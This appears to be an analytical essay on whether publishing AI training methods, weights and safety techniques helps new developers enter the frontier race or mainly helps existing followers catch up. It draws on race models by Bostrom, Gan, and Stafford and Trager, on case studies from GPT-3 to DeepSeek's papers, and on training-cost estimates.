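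These results make it unlikely that a published method could bring a small outsider to the frontier, but methods may still matter between leaders. Mertens and colleagues explain how the frontier moved over two years in which computing power grew enormously, whereas two rivals at a given moment may have similar amounts of it. In the invented race, A and B have the same computing power, so the method accounts for the whole gap between them. The figures are also rough, because outsiders estimated the computing power behind several large proprietary models and the study leaves out models that reason at length before answering.

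Secrecy could also keep developers with small budgets behind for longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how these developers catch up with the frontier through progress that everyone shares, and acknowledges that proprietary methods could slow this considerably. Catch-up would still continue in the long run unless shared progress stopped altogether.

### Bostrom's case against late openness

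Bostrom expects openness to make the race closer and add competitors. He uses "openness" to mean releasing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as soon as practicable. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so their capabilities become more similar and more of them can build something close to the best AI.

In this argument, closeness and number play different roles. Closeness removes the leader's option to pause, which matters most if a control method takes, say, six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. It also makes the leader more likely to fall behind if it uses a safety measure that slows down the AI itself, perhaps a hundredfold.

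The number of developers matters because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless one, as in the unilateralist's curse, and finds it harder to agree on restraint. Bostrom doesn't estimate which effect is larger. If publication mostly helps existing followers, its main effect should be that the leader loses the option to pause.

Openness could bring in many more entrants if progress is limited by ideas rather than chips. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building an AI requires several key ideas. Suppose it requires five, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in the time available. A group of ten such researchers has a 65 percent chance of finding each, so it is almost 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five. If the first four ideas are public, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one. Publication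 therefore gives small groups a real chance against large ones in this model. The evidence on computing power makes this scenario look less likely for now.

Timing also matters, because a method published many years before the end of the race would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. Bostrom considers a policy of starting open and closing later, but notes that openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of AI if a developer can stop publishing at the critical moment. A credible promise would reduce risk because developers that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety, which amounts to lower enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

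### When developers share every finding at once

Gan reaches a much more favourable conclusion about openness by considering the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier and reach the goal together, so each of *N* labs has a 1/*N* chance of the prize, however much research it does.

When one lab does slightly more research, it advances the shared frontier, so every lab arrives sooner. Because the lab does one *N*th of the total research, it brings arrival forward by one *N*th as much as an equal increase by all the labs would, and adds one *N*th as much danger. These fractions cancel, so the lab weighs the value of arriving sooner against the full danger, just as a common authority would. In the terms of Gan's racing model, the labs slow down until *V*, the danger that one more month of delay would remove,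 falls to the monthly discount rate *r*.

In the three-lab baseline, labs that share everything use an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent when they race. Removing the prize for speed while leaving the labs on separate frontiers would lower the figure only to 0.33 percent, because each lab would still consider only a third of the danger it creates by rushing. The condition *V* = *r* doesn't contain *N*, so an entrant that also shared everything would leave the pace unchanged.

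In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the gap is also zero when equally capable teams abandon safety, but those teams run separate projects, and any of them can win by taking slightly more risk than the others. A lab on Gan's shared frontier has no way to get ahead. Closeness is dangerous when a small effort can turn a tie into a win, and publishing one method doesn't prevent that. In the invented race, B catches up with A, but both can start work on the next secret the same day.

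Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal:

- Releases come with a delay, which gives the publishing lab a head start. With Gan's baseline numbers, a three-month delay could raise its odds against each rival by up to 25 percent.
- Labs keep some of their research private, so they can still gain an advantage from it.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

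The model also fixes the share of computing power that each lab spends on safety, so no lab can win by cutting it. This explains much of the disagreement with Bostrom, who describes a careful leader losing to a rival that skips six months of safety work. The rival can win with a shared method if it is willing to use it sooner. Ordinary publication, in which a paper appears months late and omits the engineering details, seems closer to Bostrom's case than to Gan's. Partial openness might even be worse than either extreme, because it can erase the lead that gives the leader time for caution while still allowing any developer to pull ahead again.

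### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader can also bargain with its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states pursuing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings lasting benefit to the first state to reach it and lasting harm to the other. Neither knows how many discoveries it will take. Each smaller discovery is useful in itself, but research can cause accidents that hurt both states.

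In the cooperative equilibrium, the laggard does no research. Every time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard starts researching or the leader stops sharing, both go back to racing. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without doing research itself, and the leader is sure to win. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state does risky research.

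Whether the deal works depends on the size of the gap. In one of the numerical cases, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of two, both states keep the deal. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when smaller discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would otherwise keep researching. When they are worth less, any large enough gap prevents a race, and a laggard far enough behind may give up without being offered anything.

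Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. In the same case, if losing the race were only a quarter as bad, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. The leader would have too little to lose to give something up for certainty.

Sharing technology can work better than paying cash when a leader wants a laggard to stop racing. If the leader pays cash, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard may foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. The leader in effect accepts a smaller gap in exchange for one fewer competitor.

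Cheating makes such deals harder but not impossible. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful.

Stafford and Trager's historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also discouraged proliferation, and that some studies found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. An AI developer that receives older methods could likewise use them to prepare for a later attempt.

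This bargain differs from publication because the leader keeps the laggard out by threatening to stop sharing, and it can't withhold what it has already published. Publication would also give the discoveries to every other state, including those that had promised nothing. The model therefore supports sharing only with a particular rival. It includes only two states, so it is unclear how well the deal would hold if a third could enter.

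### Methods, weights and safety techniques

The effects of publication also depend on whether a developer publishes its methods, its safety techniques or a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

| What the developer publishes | What a recipient still needs | Effect on who passes a fixed bar | Effect on gaps at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Chips for training, data and skilled staff | Lets in those who were just short | Narrows them for well-equipped followers |
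| Weights | Chips to run the model | Lets in almost everyone, up to the level of that model | Narrows them if the model is near the best and followers can build on it |
| Safety techniques | A model to apply them to, and the will to do so | Little | Little, unless they also raise capability |

Releasing weights spreads an existing capability much further than publishing methods does, because recipients don't have to pay for training. Pilz and colleagues also stress that nobody can reverse such a release. But a recipient with few chips still can't build the next model, so releasing weights may give thousands of recipients a dangerous capability without adding a competitor at the frontier. A published method stays useful for later and larger models, which makes it more valuable to a rival with a large training budget.

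Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Gan gives a reason to expect somewhat less benefit. If safety research became 25 percent more productive in every lab, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same pace. But racing labs would respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

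Some safety techniques also make a model more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Publishing such a method could help a follower catch up, much as publishing a training method could.

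## What has happened to entry and gaps when methods were published?

The developers that have used published training methods most were nearly all training large models already. Many smaller groups have also reproduced the methods, but mostly on small models far from the frontier. It is harder to tell whether publication narrowed the gaps, because followers have sometimes caught up just as quickly with leaders that kept their methods secret.

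The table lists the main cases. The last column counts from publication to the follower's model.

| What the developer published | Who used it | Already training large models? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper (OpenAI, May 2020) | DeepMind, for Gopher | Yes | 7 months |
| | Meta, for OPT-175B | Yes | 23 months |
| Llama papers and weights (Meta, from February 2023) | DeepSeek, for its first large model | No | Under a year |
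| V3 paper (DeepSeek, December 2024) | Moonshot AI, for Kimi K2 | Yes | About 7 months |
| R1 paper (DeepSeek, January 2025) | University and open-source groups | No, and they used small models | Under 100 days |
| Sparse attention (DeepSeek, September 2025) | Z.ai, for GLM-5 | Yes | 4 to 5 months |
| | Mistral, for Large 4 | Yes | 13 months |

### GPT-3

OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 described the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced who built similar models over the next two years. DeepMind had a better one within seven months. Meta was the first developer to finish a deliberate copy, which took almost two years.

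Cottier is 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this kind from those two years came from a machine learning company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 and failed, even though it could read the same paper.

The most useful thing rivals learned from GPT-3 was that the approach worked. Cottier says DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making it bigger would bring such predictable benefits. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up imitators more than any other factor in the study, whereas publishing all the training settings saves a copier only about 8 percent of the computing cost. OpenAI could therefore have kept the method secret and still revealed much of what was useful to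 rivals by showing people the model.

Some evidence suggests that publishing technical details helps weaker developers more. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI's project by two months and Meta's by only two weeks. Even with public code, however, EleutherAI would have lacked the chips it needed.

These figures are rough. They come from nine models, about 30 interviews and email exchanges, and a good deal of guesswork, as Cottier acknowledges.

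One new developer from this period, Anthropic, did reach the frontier. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and several of them had built GPT-3, so they presumably had little need of the paper.

### Llama

Meta published papers about its Llama models together with the weights, so it is difficult to separate the effect of publishing the methods from that of releasing the models. Meta was also behind the leading developers at the time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives Llama 2, from July 2023, an average score of 39.9 on four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the best closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). But Meta was the publisher, so its progress is little evidence of how publication affected other developers.

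The best example of entry through publication is probably DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023. The design of its first large model largely followed Llama's. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, already had thousands of AI chips, so DeepSeek had most of the other resources it needed. In theory, this is the kind of outsider that a published method can bring in. But DeepSeek also did a lot of original research, and it might still have entered without Llama, a little later.

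Mistral, a French company founded in the same year, is a less clear case because its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, had helped create Llama at Meta. He would have known how to train such a model even if Meta had not published the paper.

### Small copies of DeepSeek's reasoning model

DeepSeek then published two influential papers of its own. The V3 paper described how the company had trained a large general-purpose model cheaply. A month later, the R1 paper described how to turn that model into a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

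Imitations of DeepSeek-R1 followed quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reviews studies that achieved comparable results with similar training procedures and public data, even though DeepSeek had not released all the details.

The models in these studies tended to be much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several of the studies. In one, researchers from Stanford and Berkeley trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 114,000 carefully chosen reasoning examples, and it did at least as well as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version of R1. In another, a model with about 7 billion parameters solved 43.3 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition.

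These projects show that DeepSeek's technique was easy to obtain, but not that new competitors had entered the race. The Stanford and Berkeley researchers started from a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, so they avoided the most expensive stage of training. To build a better model the next year, they would have needed Alibaba or another large developer to train a better starting model.

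### DeepSeek's methods in large models

We can see what larger developers took from DeepSeek by looking at how their models are built. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to determine which parts of the earlier text matter for the next word. DeepSeek developed two ways to make attention more efficient. *Latent attention* stores a compressed record of the text, and *sparse attention* uses only the most relevant parts of it.

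Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists the attention mechanisms in 138 models whose designs are public. Latent attention or a close variant appears in 36 of them. Six of those are DeepSeek's, and the other 30 come from about a dozen organisations.

Of the 14 models that use sparse attention, 13 come from seven organisations other than DeepSeek. Six of the seven (Z.ai, Tencent, Moonshot AI, Baidu, Mistral and the Russian bank Sber) were training large models before DeepSeek released the method. In 2022, Z.ai had helped to build a model that Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3. The seventh organisation, Naive, adapted a model by the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. So this method, at least, spread almost entirely among existing developers.

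The borrowing goes in several directions. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used the same latent attention as DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot AI later published its own attention method, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* records that Z.ai used it in 34 of the 45 layers of a model released in August 2026. This sharing should keep the followers close to one another, but it does less to bring them closer to the leaders, because the leaders can read the same papers.

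Moonshot AI's latest models allow a rough before-and-after comparison of adopting DeepSeek's sparse attention. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights were released. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI converted 24 of K3's layers to sparse attention, and the lag at release fell to 64 days. But the company also trained the model further, which probably accounts for most of the improvement, because sparse attention mainly reduces the compute needed to process long texts.

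A developer also doesn't need these methods to do well. Amazon (2026) reports that its Ergo, which uses neither method, scores 74.2 percent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 59.1 percent for Mistral Large 4, which uses both.

### Ergo and Large 4

Both of these late-2026 models came from developers that were already competing. Amazon had announced four models in its Nova 2 family a year before Ergo (Amazon, 2025). Mistral had been releasing models since 2023, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its science team has grown from three people to about 300. Mistral used a published method and Amazon may have used other published methods, but money, chips and experience could explain either result.

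How much followers have caught up also depends on the test. On DeepSWE, Ergo is one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Ergo scores 20.5 percent and Fable 5.2 scores 72.6 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE but scores only 13.1 percent on the long tasks. Because Amazon designed the private test, it might favor Ergo over other open-weight models, but that would hardly explain why a competitor's model is so far ahead. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern earlier: open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Studies that rely on public tests may therefore exaggerate how much followers have caught up.

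Newer developers have also started training large models. Reflection AI, a start-up, released its Beam model in October 2026. Beam scores 42 percent on DeepSWE. On a test of scientific computing tasks, it scores 1 percent, compared with 70 percent for Fable 5.2. Reflection AI does not yet have a real chance of winning the race.

### How many outsiders could afford to enter?

Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen. That is about 5.8 million chip-hours. Assuming a price of $4 per chip-hour, the training run cost about $23 million.

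Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that failed runs and earlier experiments brought the total for computing to $49 million, about four times as much. The same ratio would put the cost of Large 4 at around $90 million before salaries.

We can make a similar calculation for models whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated. The table assumes the same price, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, and a total four times as large as the final run. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

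| Model | Released | Score | Calculations | Final run | Total computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $6 million | $26 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $73 million | $290 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $560 million | $2.2 billion |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and Epoch AI calls its own figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Still, the differences are large, and following takes much less computing power than leading. Moonshot AI used perhaps a tenth as much as OpenAI to reach nearly the same score five months later.

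A published method can lower these costs considerably. Cottier estimates that DeepMind's 2022 research on balancing model size against training data cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third. An equally effective method would reduce the cost of a model like Kimi K2.5 from $26 million to about $9 million. Dozens of start-ups, universities and government programmes could probably raise $9 million but not $26 million.

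For a model on the scale of Grok 4, the cost would fall from $2.2 billion to about $740 million. Few organisations have a budget between those two figures for a single model, and many of those that do, such as the largest technology companies, are already in the race. Grok 4 is well over a year old, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, so current frontier models presumably cost more. Even an excellent published method might therefore bring in a handful of new frontier developers at most, and quite possibly none.

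The market looks much as one would expect given these costs. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes many developers of open-weight models in 2025 but only four substantial providers of closed models.

### What else could explain the catching up?

Meta's final training run for its copy of GPT-3 cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, partly because computing had become cheaper. Cottier points out that Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient. A developer that waits two years can copy an old model for much less, regardless of what the original developer published.

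But computing power can't be the whole explanation. According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek's V3.2 (December 2025) scored 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 and used only a fifth as much training compute. Better methods or better data must account for much of that difference, though some of the methods were DeepSeek's own.

Researchers also take know-how with them when they move. Both Anthropic and Mistral began with researchers who had built important models elsewhere. Cottier estimates that a developer with $10 million for computing could have copied GPT-3 with about four people who had, between them, two years' full-time experience of training fairly large language models. If a few experienced people are enough, hiring them may help an entrant more than any published paper.

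Another possibility is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. A follower can do this without knowing how the better model works. DeepSeek made the small versions of R1 this way, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs. Distillation would also help explain why so many followers stay a few months behind, since it is easier to approach the model that produced the outputs than to overtake it.

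Finally, followers may discover a method for themselves. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, another developer would have made the same discoveries within about six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it showed what the model could do but did not explain how to train it. DeepSeek worked out a method anyway and released R1 after 130 days, which is R1's lag behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model on the same day as R1.

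R1 also seems to have narrowed the gap a great deal before anyone could build on its paper. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 almost ten months behind the closed frontier in December 2024, and R1, released less than a month later, about four months behind. The two figures come from different indices, so the true change may be smaller, but DeepSeek narrowed the gap through its own research rather than by reading a rival's paper.

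In a more systematic comparison, Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 34 percent of the differences in performance between models to which company made them, and only 3 to 10 percent to progress shared by the whole field. This suggests a lot of useful knowledge stays inside companies, but it doesn't quite measure the effect of publication. If only five developers adopt a published method, the analysis will attribute part of the benefit to those five companies.

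### When the leaders publish less

In 2022, Cottier thought it 70 percent likely that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models. OpenAI did so within months, leaving the model's size, training data and computing power out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. Epoch AI's table has no estimate of training compute for most of the closed models released since, and Franzen notes that this makes it hard to compare how efficiently developers train models. Open-weight developers also withhold information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined fully described the training data.

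The gaps between the leading AI developers have clearly not widened since they became more secretive. If publication were the main thing that lets followers catch up, secrecy should have slowed them down. DeepMind took seven months to beat GPT-3 with the help of OpenAI's paper. Rivals took about a year to overtake GPT-4, which is consistent with secrecy slowing them, but DeepSeek needed only four months to match o1-preview. Since then, the lead has changed hands every few months. The gaps might be even smaller if the leaders still published their methods.

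The evidence on followers is mixed. The average lag of open-weight models in Epoch AI's index has grown from three months to four. *How far behind are open models?* likewise finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. But yaroslavvb estimates that after R1 the gap shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. Mozilla finds that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

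Entry at the top has stopped, at least for now. The three developers within three months of the best model at the end of 2026 were all competing by 2023. Secrecy may partly explain this, but so may the cost of training, which rose over the same period. Below the top, newcomers such as Reflection AI keep arriving, perhaps because DeepSeek and other open-weight developers still describe their methods in detail. This gives the leaders an advantage, because they can learn much more from DeepSeek's papers than DeepSeek can from theirs.

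### How strongly do the cases favour catch-up?

The cases suggest fairly strongly that the developers who use published methods near the frontier are mostly existing ones catching up rather than new entrants. DeepSeek is the only clear example of a newcomer that used a published method and became an important competitor, and it had a rich parent company. The evidence that publication caused these developers' progress is much weaker, because nearly all of them also had more chips, new staff or a competitor's product to learn from.

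Catch-up and entry are also harder to tell apart for a developer like Moonshot AI. It was already training models when DeepSeek published, so its progress since then is catch-up. But if it was too far behind in 2024 to have a real chance of winning and now has one, the number of competitors has also risen by one.

### A study that could decide the question

Researchers could isolate the effect of publication by studying the time between a discovery and its paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by about nine months. During such a delay, competitors can't read about the method. If followers gain on the leader only after the paper comes out, publication probably helped them, but if they gain just as fast beforehand, they must be learning in some other way.

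The researchers would need a list of perhaps 50 methods, with the dates when a developer first used each one and when it published it. They would then track each follower's lag behind the leader every month, along with the follower's computing power, its hires from the leader and its use of the leader's models. Developers would have to share some of this information confidentially.

Ordinary delays are not random, though. Cottier believes that OpenAI and DeepMind held back their papers partly to keep powerful models from spreading, so the methods they delayed may be the ones that mattered most. In a better test, several developers would randomly choose half of the papers they were willing to publish and delay them by six months. They would lose little by doing so, and any difference in how fast competitors gained on them would be hard to attribute to anything but the delay.

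This would measure catch-up much better than entry. Only a few newcomers have come near the frontier since 2020, so even if publication doubled the rate of entry, a study lasting several years could miss it. Researchers could study entry indirectly by giving a new method to teams with computing budgets of, say, $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and measuring how much closer to the frontier it brought each team. They could then count the organisations outside the race with budgets large enough for the method to make them competitive.
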